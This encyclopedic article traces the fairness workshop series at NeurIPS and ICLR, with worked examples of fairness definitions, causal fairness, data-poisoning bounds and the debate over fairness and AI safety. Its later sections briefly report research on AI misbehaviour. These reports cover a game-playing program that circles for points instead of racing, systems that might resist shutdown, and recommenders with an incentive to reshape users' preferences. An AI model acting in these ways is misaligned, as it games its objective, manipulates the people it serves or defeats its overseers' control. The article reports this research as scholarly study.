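# The "Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of" workshops and their place in fairness and AI safety research

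## The workshop series and the conferences around it

"Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of..." is a series of research workshops on fairness in machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a person. The workshop met every December from 2020 to 2024 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest meetings in the field, and for a sixth time in April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The title is left open because the organisers complete it differently each time. They have paired fairness with causality, privacy, time and measurement, and in 2026 with AI alignment, which is usually considered part of AI safety. The series is therefore a convenient place to see how far fairness and safety research overlap.

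### Fairness, safety and the terms between them

Algorithmic fairness is research on defining, measuring and reducing unjust differences in how automated systems treat people or groups. The standard examples are sentencing, medical diagnosis and lending, which all appear in the opening sentence of the abstract for the first workshop, NeurIPS's *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability*.

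There is no agreed definition of a fair system. In NeurIPS's *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics and Evaluation*, the organisers of the 2024 edition sorted existing definitions by four contrasts. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, while group fairness requires a chosen statistic, such as the approval rate or the error rate, to be equal across groups. Statistical definitions are based only on the pattern of outcomes, whereas causal definitions depend on whether a protected attribute, such as race, caused a decision. Some definitions require equal results across groups, and others require only the best attainable result for the worst-off group. Most definitions assess a system at one point in time, but some cover its effects over time.

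Even within group fairness, two reasonable measures can give conflicting results for the same system. Suppose a bank runs a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes (here "approve" and "refuse"), on 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Sixty applicants in group A and 30 in group B would repay a loan. In both groups, the classifier approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

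| | Would repay | Approved, would repay | Approved, would not repay | Approved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100) | 60 | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Group B (100) | 30 | 24 | 7 | 31 |

Good borrowers have the same 80% chance of approval in either group, so comparing error rates shows no unfairness. But the groups' overall approval rates differ by 21 percentage points, which violates demographic parity, the standard that approval rates should be equal.

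The bank cannot fix this by lending to more people in group B. To approve 52 people there, it must make 21 more loans, but it has refused only six good borrowers in that group. At least 15 of the new loans would go to people who will default, and the classifier would then approve at least 31% of bad borrowers in group B, against 10% in group A. More generally, let *t* be the approval rate among people who would repay, *f* the rate among people who would not, and *p* the share of a group who would repay. The group's overall approval rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap in approval rates is (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *p*, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in this example. The gap closes only if the two groups repay at the same rate, or if the classifier cannot tell good borrowers from bad. Otherwise somebody has to decide which measure matters,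 which is as much a moral and legal question as a technical one.

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems that fail, that people misuse or that escape human control. Some authors use the term only for catastrophic risks, which causes a fair amount of misunderstanding. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what people intend or value. Fairness belongs to the field of AI ethics, which also covers accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI.

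The workshop's organisers placed their own work under the label "trustworthy machine learning". In *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Causality and Robustness*, the abstract for the 2021 edition, Schrouff, Dieng and colleagues use the term for fields that include fairness, robustness (whether a model keeps working when its inputs change or someone tampers with them), interpretability (whether people can understand how a model works) and privacy.

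The workshop series covers both AI safety and ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which sorts several thousand papers, classes robustness and interpretability as safety, and fairness and privacy as ethics. By those definitions, the series included both fields as early as 2020, with a workshop on fairness and interpretability. The classification is only a rough guide, since much robustness research has nothing to do with catastrophe or loss of control, but it does mean that the series shared ground with safety research years before "alignment" appeared in its title.

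### Six editions

A NeurIPS workshop is a one-day meeting held alongside the main conference. A group of researchers proposes a theme, invites speakers and collects short papers, which authors present mostly as posters. Most of these papers are non-archival, meaning they do not appear in formal proceedings and can still be published at a conference or in a journal. People therefore bring unfinished work or work headed for publication elsewhere.

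The 2021 edition ran online for eleven and a half hours. Schrouff and colleagues scheduled six invited talks, six longer talks presenting accepted papers, ten three-minute poster videos, two poster sessions, a round of small-group discussions and a panel. Dieng, Rateike and colleagues (2023) report in *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy (AFCP) 2022* that 65 reviewers and 9 meta-reviewers handled 36 papers of four to nine pages and 15 one-page abstracts for the 2022 edition. Each submission received at least three reviews. The workshop accepted 23 of the papers and 11 of the abstracts, and more than 100 researchers took part in its roundtables.

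The organisers then considered 14 of the accepted papers for a proceedings volume, but authors took up the offer for only four. Dieng (2022), in *[NeurIPS 2022 Workshop] Call for Papers* had made publication optional, even for papers that reviewers rated highly. Most authors probably declined because they wanted to keep their work eligible for a bigger venue.

| Year | Theme joined to fairness | Conference | Proceedings volume |
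|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Causality and interpretability | NeurIPS, online | None known |
| 2021 | Causality and robustness | NeurIPS, online | PMLR 171: preface and 4 papers |
| 2022 | Causality and privacy | NeurIPS, New Orleans and online | PMLR 214: preface and 4 papers |
| 2023 | Time | NeurIPS | None known |
| 2024 | Metrics and evaluation | NeurIPS, Vancouver | PMLR 279: preface and 8 papers |
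| 2026 | Alignment procedures and agentic systems | ICLR | None known |

PMLR, the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, publishes volumes for conferences and workshops. As of September 2024, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Time Workshop (AFT)*, the series' entry in dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, had volumes for 2021 and 2022 but none for 2020 or 2023. *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* (Tang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 groups of authors on the 2026 ICLR programme. Agentic systems are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence.

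Dieng (2024), in *[NeurIPS 2024 workshop] Call for Papers*, counted the Vancouver meeting as the fifth, and Dieng (2026), in *[CFP] ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop*, counted the ICLR meeting as the sixth, so the gap in the table means there was no workshop in 2025.

The three volumes are therefore an incomplete record of the series. They hold sixteen research papers, fewer than the organisers accepted in 2022 alone. They also include a disproportionate amount of work by the organisers and people close to them. Golnoosh Farnadi, an editor of PMLR's *Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Through the Lens of Metrics and Evaluation*, is a co-author of three of its eight papers. That is common enough at a small workshop, but it makes the proceedings somewhat unrepresentative of the series.

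Farnadi, who works in Montréal, has organised every edition since 2021 with Awa Dieng of Google and Miriam Rateike, who was at Saarland University for most of that time. Jessica Schrouff, who was at DeepMind during the 2022 edition, co-organised in 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2026. Newer organisers have tended to have papers at the workshop before helping to run it. Jamelle Watson-Daniels and Zeyu Tang both had papers at the 2023 edition, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Time*. Watson-Daniels became an organiser the following year, and Tang is listed first among the 2026 organisers. Prakhar Ganesh, listed second, wrote one of the 2024 papers with Farnadi.

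Two days after the 2022 workshop, Farnadi, Liao and Creager (2022) taught a NeurIPS tutorial, *Algorithmic Fairness*, which covered fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability and how they interact. The tutorial included all the themes of the first three workshops except causality.

### FAccT and AIES

Someone with a new paper on fairness has two obvious conferences to send it to, and both date from 2018.

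The first conference, FAccT, was formerly called FAT*. Its 2018 meeting was held that February at New York University's law school, with more than 450 people expected. The founders built the conference on several smaller workshops and on FAT/ML (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning), a workshop that had been running for over four years. The conference changed its name to FAccT immediately after the 2020 meeting, according to the historical note in its *Sponsors and Supporters*. The second conference, AIES, covers AI, ethics and society, and was set up jointly by two professional bodies, AAAI and ACM. It began as a small gathering alongside AAAI's main conference and is now a separate event.

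FAccT and AIES are now both much larger than any of the workshops. FAccT (2026) received 985 full papers, 21.3% more than the year before, and accepted 325. AIES (2025) sent 748 papers to reviewers and accepted 238; in 2018 it had 162 submissions. Each conference accepted about a third of these papers, while the 2022 workshop accepted 64% of its full papers.

The difference in reviewing is smaller than those rates suggest. FAccT gives each paper three anonymous reviewers, and the 2022 workshop promised at least as many. FAccT then adds an author rebuttal, an area chair who weighs the discussion and, since 2026, a second round for promising papers. That year the chairs accepted 109 papers outright and sent 304 back for revision, of which 216 got in, so two-thirds of the final programme had been revised and reviewed again. AIES also hides the names of authors and reviewers from one another,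 and it asks that every submission be ready to publish.

All three venues give authors a similar choice about whether to archive their full paper. FAccT and AIES let authors publish only an abstract, mainly to accommodate lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, whose journals will not take work that has already appeared in conference proceedings. Most FAccT authors choose full publication, but most authors at the workshop, nearly all of whom come from computer science and plan to submit to a conference, did not.

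The disciplines differ more sharply. FAccT invites work from computer science, engineering, the humanities, law and the social sciences, and its 2026 programme reflects that range. Of 325 papers, 115 listed evaluation as their main area, 78 people's experiences with computing systems, 40 power and practice, 30 law, and 30 normative questions. Only 32 listed the design and deployment of systems, where a new fairness algorithm would most naturally fit. FAccT also has a track for critique and art. The 2026 conference included a session on weaving obsolete cables into an installation with a collective of older feminist artists, and another on drafting AI policy with transgender communities. AIES draws its programme chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy.

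The workshop is narrower. The 2022 call asked for theoretical or empirical results that demonstrate an approach, and "Fair Clustering Using Antidote Data", from the 2021 volume, is a typical submission. The workshop was a meeting of machine learning researchers at a machine learning conference, though it also invited speakers from outside the field, including a legal scholar on the 2022 panel.

That location matters because of how safety and ethics research is spread out. Roytburg and Miller collected conference papers from 2020 to 2025, except those from NeurIPS 2025, and kept the ones mainly about AI safety or AI ethics.

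| Venue | Papers collected | Kept as safety or ethics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIES | 583 | 535 | 92% |
| FAccT | 890 | 814 | 91% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,038 | 7% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 602 | 6% |

NeurIPS published more of this work than FAccT did, and nearly twice as much as AIES, but it made up only one in fifteen NeurIPS papers. Fairness researchers may therefore have more trouble finding colleagues at NeurIPS than at FAccT, which makes a day in one room with a hundred of them more valuable there. The table excludes papers that don't appear in proceedings, so it understates the amount of this work presented at NeurIPS, though by how much is unknown.

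### Other NeurIPS workshops

In 2022, NeurIPS hosted two related workshops alongside the Lens series, one on ML Safety and the other on Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning. It hosted Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research in 2023 and 2024, and Pluralistic Alignment, on aligning AI with people whose values differ, in 2024.

Each of these took a problem area or a kind of model as its subject. For five years running, much the same team of Lens organisers kept fairness as the subject and changed what they compared it with. The drawback is that the workshops covered safety only where it affected fairness. FAT/ML is the most similar series, but it grew into a conference, while the Lens series has remained a workshop.

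### AI safety in the calls for papers

The calls for papers are good evidence that the chairs of all three venues want to be seen as welcoming safety research, though on different terms. They are only weak evidence of what the venues accept.

AIES is the most open of these conferences. Its call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), lists fairness and bias alongside "control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems". Scalable oversight, a core concern of alignment research, means supervising systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly.

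FAccT's 2026 call includes value alignment, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety". One of that year's tutorials covered guardrails, the filters that block harmful inputs to and outputs from language models. But the call excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns" and work that does not engage deeply with the social side of computing.

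An essay on how a future superintelligence might seize power would probably fail the call's first test, while a study of harm from a product already on sale would pass both tests. The call's wording does not settle harder cases, such as an experiment in which researchers place an existing model in an artificial situation to see whether it deceives them, where the behaviour is real but the danger is a forecast. A purely mathematical paper on fair clustering might fail the requirement of social engagement more readily than an alignment paper based on interviews.

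The workshop's calls for papers shifted toward safety and alignment between 2022 and 2026. Dieng's 2022 list of topics included counterfactuals and encrypted data, but not safety or alignment. In 2024, "red-teaming, alignment, safety" appeared as the last item. By 2026, the first topic was the normative foundations of alignment and fairness, and general work on fairness had moved to a paragraph at the end, where Dieng told authors it was still welcome.

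## 2020 to 2022: fairness joined with causality, interpretability, robustness and privacy

### Causality and interpretability

The first workshop, in December 2020, grew out of disappointment with statistical measures of fairness. In the NeurIPS programme, the organisers called these measures an important first step that had immediately run into problems, and they proposed two remedies. One was causality, in which researchers model how the world produces the data and then define fairness within that model. The other was interpretability, which would help people judge a system against their own values.

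Jon Kleinberg, an invited speaker, argued that because an algorithm has explicit inputs and an explicit goal, auditors can search it for discrimination in ways that would be essentially impossible with a human decision-maker. He also warned that simplifying an algorithm to make it readable, by giving it fewer facts about each person, can make it both less accurate and less equitable.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) uses a well-known admissions example to show why causality matters for fairness. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. Yet each department admitted men and women at about the same rate; more of the women had applied to the most selective department. Departments that preferred men could have produced the same gap, so the overall rates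 alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Error rates have a different weakness because they depend on records that may be unfair. If police are quicker to report parole violations by minorities, a model can predict those reports equally accurately for every group and still repeat the bias.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, had already proposed a causal definition. Matt Kusner went on to co-organise the 2020 workshop, and a co-author, Ricardo Silva, spoke at it. On their definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

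P(Ŷ(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ(*a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

*A* is the protected attribute, *X* is everything else the system observes, and Ŷ(*a′*) is the prediction the system would make if *A* had been *a′*. The equation must hold for every prediction *y* and every alternative group *a′*. Both sides describe the same person, with the same observed *x* and *a*.

Kusner and colleagues gave a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but drive no more aggressively. In a version with invented numbers, a driver's taste for red cars equals aggressiveness plus 2 inside the group, and aggressiveness alone outside it.

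For a driver in the group with a taste of 5 for red cars, the first step is to infer the hidden trait, an aggressiveness of 3. The second step is to change the driver's group in the model, and the third is to recalculate the taste, which falls to 3. An insurer that sets prices by taste for red cars would therefore charge this driver less in the counterfactual world, so its prices are unfair. An insurer that also knows the driver's race can subtract the 2 that group membership adds and charge the same in both worlds. Deleting race from the data makes this system less fair because it prevents that correction.

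The corrected prices also have the same average in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity. A later paper claimed that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. Demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, because an insurer could equalise average prices and still overcharge the careful drivers in one group.

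### Hu's objection and the organisers' own doubts

Lily Hu, another invited speaker in 2020, objected to the first step of the causal approach, which is to draw arrows from race to other variables in a causal diagram. Hu argued that to draw them, a researcher must already hold a view of what race is and how it works in society, and that this is most of what we need to know to decide whether something is racial discrimination. The talk's title came from a joke about an economist on a desert island who proposes to open a tin of food by assuming a can opener.

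For the Berkeley figures, a causal diagram would run from gender to choice of department to admission. Whether that path counts as discrimination depends on why women chose those departments and whether the university should be held responsible for those reasons. Loftus and colleagues said that causal methods can treat some paths as acceptable and others not, but someone has to decide which are acceptable. The insurer example also depends on an unstated choice, since it treats aggressiveness as part of the driver and taste for red cars as partly an effect of race. Deciding what stays fixed is much harder when we imagine someone with a different race and therefore, perhaps, a different neighbourhood and schooling.

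Loftus and colleagues had a partial answer, which was that researchers who adjust for such factors are usually making causal assumptions anyway and would do better to state them. That is a good reason to draw the diagram, but it doesn't meet Hu's objection, because stating a moral assumption clearly doesn't justify it. Diagrams seem more useful for showing where people disagree about discrimination than for settling the disagreement.

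The organisers came to share some of these doubts. In 2021 Schrouff and colleagues listed the right causal framing for studies of discrimination as an open question in the field. A year later, in NeurIPS's *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy*, the organisers conceded that causal methods "rely heavily on assumptions about the data generating process", and named ignorability and faithfulness. Ignorability means, roughly, that no unmeasured factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Faithfulness means that when two things show no statistical connection, this is due to the causal structure rather than to effects that happen to cancel out. Loftus and colleagues had pointed to a deeper problem, which is that two models can predict the same result for every experiment and still differ on what would have happened to a particular person.

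The 2022 organisers also acknowledged that most causal methods need data on protected attributes, which is often unavailable because of privacy law or ethical concerns. The insurer above, for example, would need to know each driver's race to set fair prices. Researchers had begun to study fairness without such data, but mostly with statistical definitions, and the organisers wanted to know whether the same could be done with causal ones.

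### Individual fairness and local robustness

The 2021 workshop replaced interpretability with robustness, and here the overlap with AI safety becomes mathematical. Schrouff and colleagues pointed to a parallel between individual fairness and local robustness. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed, is the condition

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*x′*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x′*)

for every pair of people *x* and *x′*. *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each outcome for person *x*, *D* measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and *d* measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. Local robustness is the condition that a classifier *f* gives the same output for all inputs within a small distance ε of *x*:

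*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) whenever the distance between *x* and *x′* is at most ε.

Both conditions limit how much the output can change when the input changes a little. They cover every possible nearby input, including ones that appear in no dataset, so testing on a sample cannot establish that a model meets either condition. Researchers need a proof, or at least a determined search for the worst case.

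Individual fairness sometimes implies local robustness. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.7 probability of approval, and *D* is the difference between two approval probabilities. Under individual fairness, anyone within distance 0.2 of this applicant has a probability of at least 0.5. If the bank approves everyone at 0.5 or above, all of those people get the same decision, which is local robustness with ε = 0.2. For an applicant at 0.51, the same reasoning guarantees this only within distance 0.01.

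The difference lies in how the distance is chosen. A researcher who studies image classifiers picks ε small enough that the change leaves the right answer alone, so a cat with a few altered pixels is still a cat. The researcher can catch a mistake by looking at the picture. A university has no comparable way to check whether an applicant with good marks from a poor school is "close" to one with better marks from a rich school, because that depends on what the university thinks it owes to each of them. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set the distance, but Loftus and colleagues objected that this only replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair distance. Fairness researchers can therefore use safety researchers' methods of proof and search, but they still need another way to set *d*.

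### Toxic comments under distribution shift

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is used on, is a standard safety concern. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) asked whether a method designed to handle distribution shift would also make a classifier fairer, in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*. The workshop programme lists the talk under Creager, Madras and Zemel, three of the paper's four authors.

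The task was to flag toxic comments on news articles. The researchers used about 450,000 comments that annotators had labelled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. Annotators had labelled about 28% of the comments about Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of comments overall, so a classifier could easily learn to treat any mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

Adragna and colleagues exaggerated this pattern in the training data and reversed it in the test data. Half the comments in each set were toxic, and half mentioned the group under study. The group was mentioned in 80% of the toxic comments in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set.

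They then trained two simple classifiers. The standard one minimised its total error on the training data. The other used invariant risk minimisation, which adds a penalty if the classifier could do better on one training set by being adjusted for that set alone. The penalty favours clues that work equally well in both sets. A mention of the group is a stronger clue in one set than in the other, so the second classifier should rely on it less.

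| Group mentioned | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, invariant | Error-rate gap, standard | Error-rate gap, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

The error-rate gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the error rates on comments that mention the group and comments that don't, averaged over the two kinds of error. For three of the four groups, the invariant method improved both accuracy and fairness but lowered accuracy on data like the training data by roughly 4 to 6 points.

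These gains are real but modest. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers estimated that a classifier could reach 80% without relying on the false pattern. They also used test accuracy to help choose the settings for both classifiers, which is impossible before a real deployment.

The invariant classifier had apparently been relying on comment length, which predicted toxicity in both training sets but doesn't cause it. The researchers represented each comment first by the sum of its word vectors (lists of numbers that encode meaning) and then by their average. The two point in the same direction, but only the sum tends to grow with the length of the comment. The classifier's score on the test data fell from 62.3% with sums to 50% with averages. The method would probably fail on a site with a tight length limit.

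At the next workshop, *Balancing Fairness and Robustness via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2021) cited the toxicity study and proposed requiring only partial invariance. At the same meeting, Raab, Chen and Liu presented bounds on how far fairness carries over from one distribution to another. Such a bound is more useful to a regulator than one successful experiment, provided someone can estimate how large the shift between distributions will be.

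### Corrupted data and small groups

Data poisoning, or tampering with the data a model learns from, is another shared concern. At the second workshop, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) proved in *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data* that in some situations no learning method can undo the damage.

In their model, chance selects a fraction α of the training examples, and an adversary who knows everything about the learning method may replace those examples with anything. Let *P*₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and *P*₁ the larger group's. Konstantinov and Lampert showed that, for any learning method, there is a problem on which, with probability at least one half, the gap in approval rates exceeds that of the best available classifier by at least

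α / (2*P*₀*P*₁(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of 1. On the same problem, the error rate also rises by at least about α, unless the smaller group is tiny.

With 1% of the data corrupted and two groups of equal size, the formula gives an extra gap of 2 percentage points. The extra gap rises to nearly 11 points if the smaller group is 5% of the population, and to 51 points if that group is 1%. It grows because corrupted records can make up a larger share of a smaller group. For example, 1% of the whole dataset equals a fifth of the records of a group that makes up 5% of it.

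The proof uses two hypothetical worlds that differ only in a few rare cases. The best classifier for one world is inaccurate and unfair in the other. The adversary adds fake cases until the data from the two worlds look identical, so the learner can only guess which world the data came from. More data doesn't help, because it looks identical too.

In the full version, *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert proved that an adversary can sometimes add a fairness gap of at least α/(2*P*₀), or 10 points in the 5% case, while leaving accuracy at its best possible level. A company that checked only accuracy would not notice. They also showed that two natural learning methods keep the damage within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. "Impossible" here means that some unfairness remains however much data the learner has, though it is small for large groups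 with few corrupted records.

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) shows that part of the result can be avoided if the classifier randomly replaces some of its predictions with weighted coin tosses. If a group makes up a share *r* of the population, an adversary can distort its apparent approval rate by about α/*r*. The learner can correct for that by randomising about α/*r* of the decisions in that group, which is about α of all decisions. Enforcing demographic parity then reduces accuracy by no more, up to a constant factor, than the corruption does on its own.

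The method works less well for stricter standards. If good applicants must have the same chance of approval in every group, the loss can grow with the square root of α, which is 0.1 when α is 0.01. If the same must hold for bad applicants, an adversary can force a large loss however small α is. The coin's odds can also depend on a person's group, so two otherwise identical applicants could face different chances of approval. Individual fairness forbids this unless *d* counts their groups as a relevant difference.

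Other researchers asked instead whether a fairness requirement can repair biased data, as in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023). Konstantinov and Lampert had acknowledged that it can under specific assumptions about the bias. Their theorem covers the worst case, so it does not predict that fair learning will fail, but it is a reason to check how an organisation collects data on small groups.

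### Two arguments that fairness research matters for AI safety

While this technical work was under way, a few authors were arguing about whether fairness research helps with the largest risks from AI. On 19 November 2020, about three weeks before the first workshop, the AI safety researcher Critch (2020) scored ten fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* by how much they help to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He gave interpretability and accountability 8 out of 10 and fairness 6. Preference learning, which teaches a system what people want, and robustness to distribution shift each got 1. The workshop replaced interpretability with robustness in 2021, which by Critch's scores was a move from one of the most helpful fields to one of the least helpful.

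The scores, which Critch called "entirely subjective", rest on an argument about politics. Companies face social and political pressure to make AI produce or avoid some effect on society, which Critch called governance demands. A company can resist a demand by saying that the technology to meet it doesn't exist. When researchers publish a method that works, that excuse becomes harder to use, and legislators can more easily turn the demand into a rule. Critch thought that fairness research was providing such methods for an existing demand, and so was making the governance of AI look feasible in general. Critch also hoped that fairness researchers would object to anyone who puts all of humanity at risk without giving it a say, but admitted that most of them did not have existential risk in mind.

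Critch gave robustness and preference learning low scores because companies need both to sell products and will fund the research anyway. He argued that progress in these areas mostly puts powerful systems into use sooner.

Paul Christiano, whose work on learning from human preferences Critch had listed as an example of the 1-out-of-10 field, disagreed in the comments. He argued that if a company releases a system once its reliability and speed together pass some threshold, research that improves reliability makes the released system more reliable as well as bringing the release forward. Critch replied that reliability matters so much that companies wait for a fixed level of it, and research only changes how long they wait. Christiano also defended alignment research directly, arguing that if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do, those systems are less likely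 to competently do what nobody wants.

Neither of them offered evidence about how companies decide, though the low scores depend heavily on that. Rohin Shah, another commenter, made a better objection, because it accepts Critch's own standard. Shah argued that most governance demands will concern some vague property such as fairness. To meet such a demand, developers must first teach a system which behaviour has that property, which is close to preference learning. They must then make sure the property survives in new conditions, which is robustness. The toxicity study was a small attempt at this second step.

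Christiano's objections do little to weaken the case for fairness research, but the workshop's own papers complicate it. Critch's mechanism depends on researchers showing that demands can be met, but Konstantinov and Lampert showed that one demand sometimes can't be fully met. A company could use such a theorem as an excuse, though a regulator could also use it to write a better rule, such as one on how companies collect data, as Konstantinov and Lampert recommended.

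Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argued for a closer connection between fairness and alignment, treating algorithmic bias as a case of misalignment. For example, a parole system that produces racially biased recommendations is not doing what society wants. In this respect, they thought, AI raises the same problem as earlier technologies, which also shaped some people's lives according to other people's values.

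Gabriel and Ghazavi think the continuity ends when machines combine intelligence with autonomy. A system that pursues a goal can find ways to reach it that its designers never considered. They cite a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect points without finishing the race. More capable systems might also resist being switched off or act in ways too complex for people to supervise, problems that a biased parole system does not pose.

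Gabriel and Ghazavi thought fairness research was also relevant to AI alignment. Most technical work on alignment concerned one system and one person, and even a perfect solution to that problem would leave open whose values a system should follow when people disagree. Gabriel and Ghazavi credited the fairness, accountability and transparency community with already working on this question. Most of the workshop's 2020 and 2021 papers were about models that classify or score people. A poster by Grupen, Selman and Lee on fairness among cooperating agents was a rare exception.

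## 2023 and 2024: time, measurement and the dispute over which AI risks matter

### Fairness over time

The 2023 workshop took time as its theme, because a decision changes the people and the data that the next decision depends on. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, gives the example of predictive policing. If a police force sends more officers to one district, they record more incidents there, and a program trained on those records will direct still more officers there. The data seem to confirm the first decision whether or not the district had more crime than others.

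A rule can also meet a fairness standard every time and still do harm. The bank in the earlier example approved 52 of 100 applicants in group A and 31 of 100 in group B. If it raises group B's approvals to 52, at best 30 of those borrowers will repay and 22 will default. Suppose that a repaid loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and a default takes away 100. Suppose also that for every point a group's average score rises or falls, one more or one fewer of its 100 members would repay next time. (These figures are invented.)

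| Group B, 100 applicants | Equal error rates | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: would repay | 30 | 30 |
| Round 1: loans, of which defaults | 31, 7 | 52, 22 |
| Round 1: change in average score | +5 | −7 |
| Round 2: would repay | 35 | 23 |
| Round 2: loans, of which defaults | 35, 7 | 66, 43 |
| Round 2: change in average score | +7 | −31.5 |

Group A gains 20 points in the first round under either rule, so in the second round 80 of its members would repay and the bank approves 66. To keep approval rates equal, the bank must also make 66 loans in group B, where only 23 people would repay. An auditor who checked approval rates would find nothing wrong in either round.

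Under equal error rates, the gap between the groups in the number who would repay still grows from 30 to 45, because group A gets more of the loans that build credit. Under equal approval rates, it grows to 57.

The result depends heavily on the penalty for default. In the first round, the 21 extra loans go to six people who repay and 15 who don't, so they raise the group's average score only if each default lowers a borrower's score by less than 20 points. If the bank could identify the six good borrowers it had wrongly refused and lend only to them, the average would rise regardless of the penalty. The score also leaves out any benefit the borrowers got from having the money.

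One of the long-term definitions that Gohar and colleagues describe, return parity, would catch the problem. It compares what each group can expect in total over time:

η(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

Here π is the decision rule, *s*ₜ is a person's situation at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the decision, *R* is the resulting reward and γ is a discount on later rewards. Return parity holds if the two groups' totals differ by no more than a chosen amount ε. If *R* is the change in average score, with no discount, group A gains 50 points over the two rounds. Group B gains 12 under equal error rates, a gap of 38 points, and loses 38.5 under equal approval rates, a gap of 88.5. But *R* can also be the bank's profit, in which case return parity means only that the bank earns as much from one group as from the other.

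Any such calculation needs a model of how people respond to decisions. Rateike, Valera and Forré, who gave one of the 2023 talks, used a Markov chain, in which a person's next situation depends only on the present situation and the decision. They looked for a fixed rule that would lead to a fair state from any starting point. The paper is also in FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2024. The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes borrowers, and a bank that has never lent to most of group B has little data for building one.

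In *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, another 2023 workshop paper, Zezulka and Genin argued that the usual fairness methods overlook what happens after a model is put to use. Fairness researchers worry that algorithms will worsen existing inequalities, but they typically test a model on past data, before anyone has used it. On their view, a bank should forecast the gap between groups after it makes loans and compare it with the gap before.

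### Recommenders that change their users

Alignment researchers have a related worry about systems that change their own environment. The bank does harm because its rule doesn't account for the next round, but training a system to collect reward over many rounds encourages it to do so. Changing the environment may then be the easiest way for the system to score well.

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles a person sees, are the standard example. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argued that a recommender trained for long-term results has an incentive to shift people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Curmei (2024) wrote in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems* that such a system might get high engagement by making people more predictable instead of by predicting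 them well. Carroll and colleagues wanted designers to estimate these shifts before releasing a system, judge whether they are undesirable, and perhaps train the system to avoid them. Judging which shifts are undesirable is the hardest step, because people's tastes change all the time and somebody has to decide which changes are bad.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher and one of Carroll's co-authors, also co-wrote the 2023 workshop paper *The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* with Andreas Haupt, Curmei and others. It describes an experiment then under way on YouTube, in which 500 people in the United States were to use a browser extension for three months. The extension randomly assigns each person to a control or treatment group. The control group sees YouTube's usual personalised recommendations. For the treatment group, the extension replaces some of these with the generic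 ones that logged-out visitors see. The researchers wanted to know whether personalisation makes people use the site more, whether it narrows what they watch, and whether generic recommendations push everyone towards the same popular videos.

Random assignment matters because people who get narrow recommendations may have had narrow tastes to begin with. The extension also records both the personalised and the generic recommendations each time, so the researchers can relate people's behaviour to how much the extension changed their recommendations.

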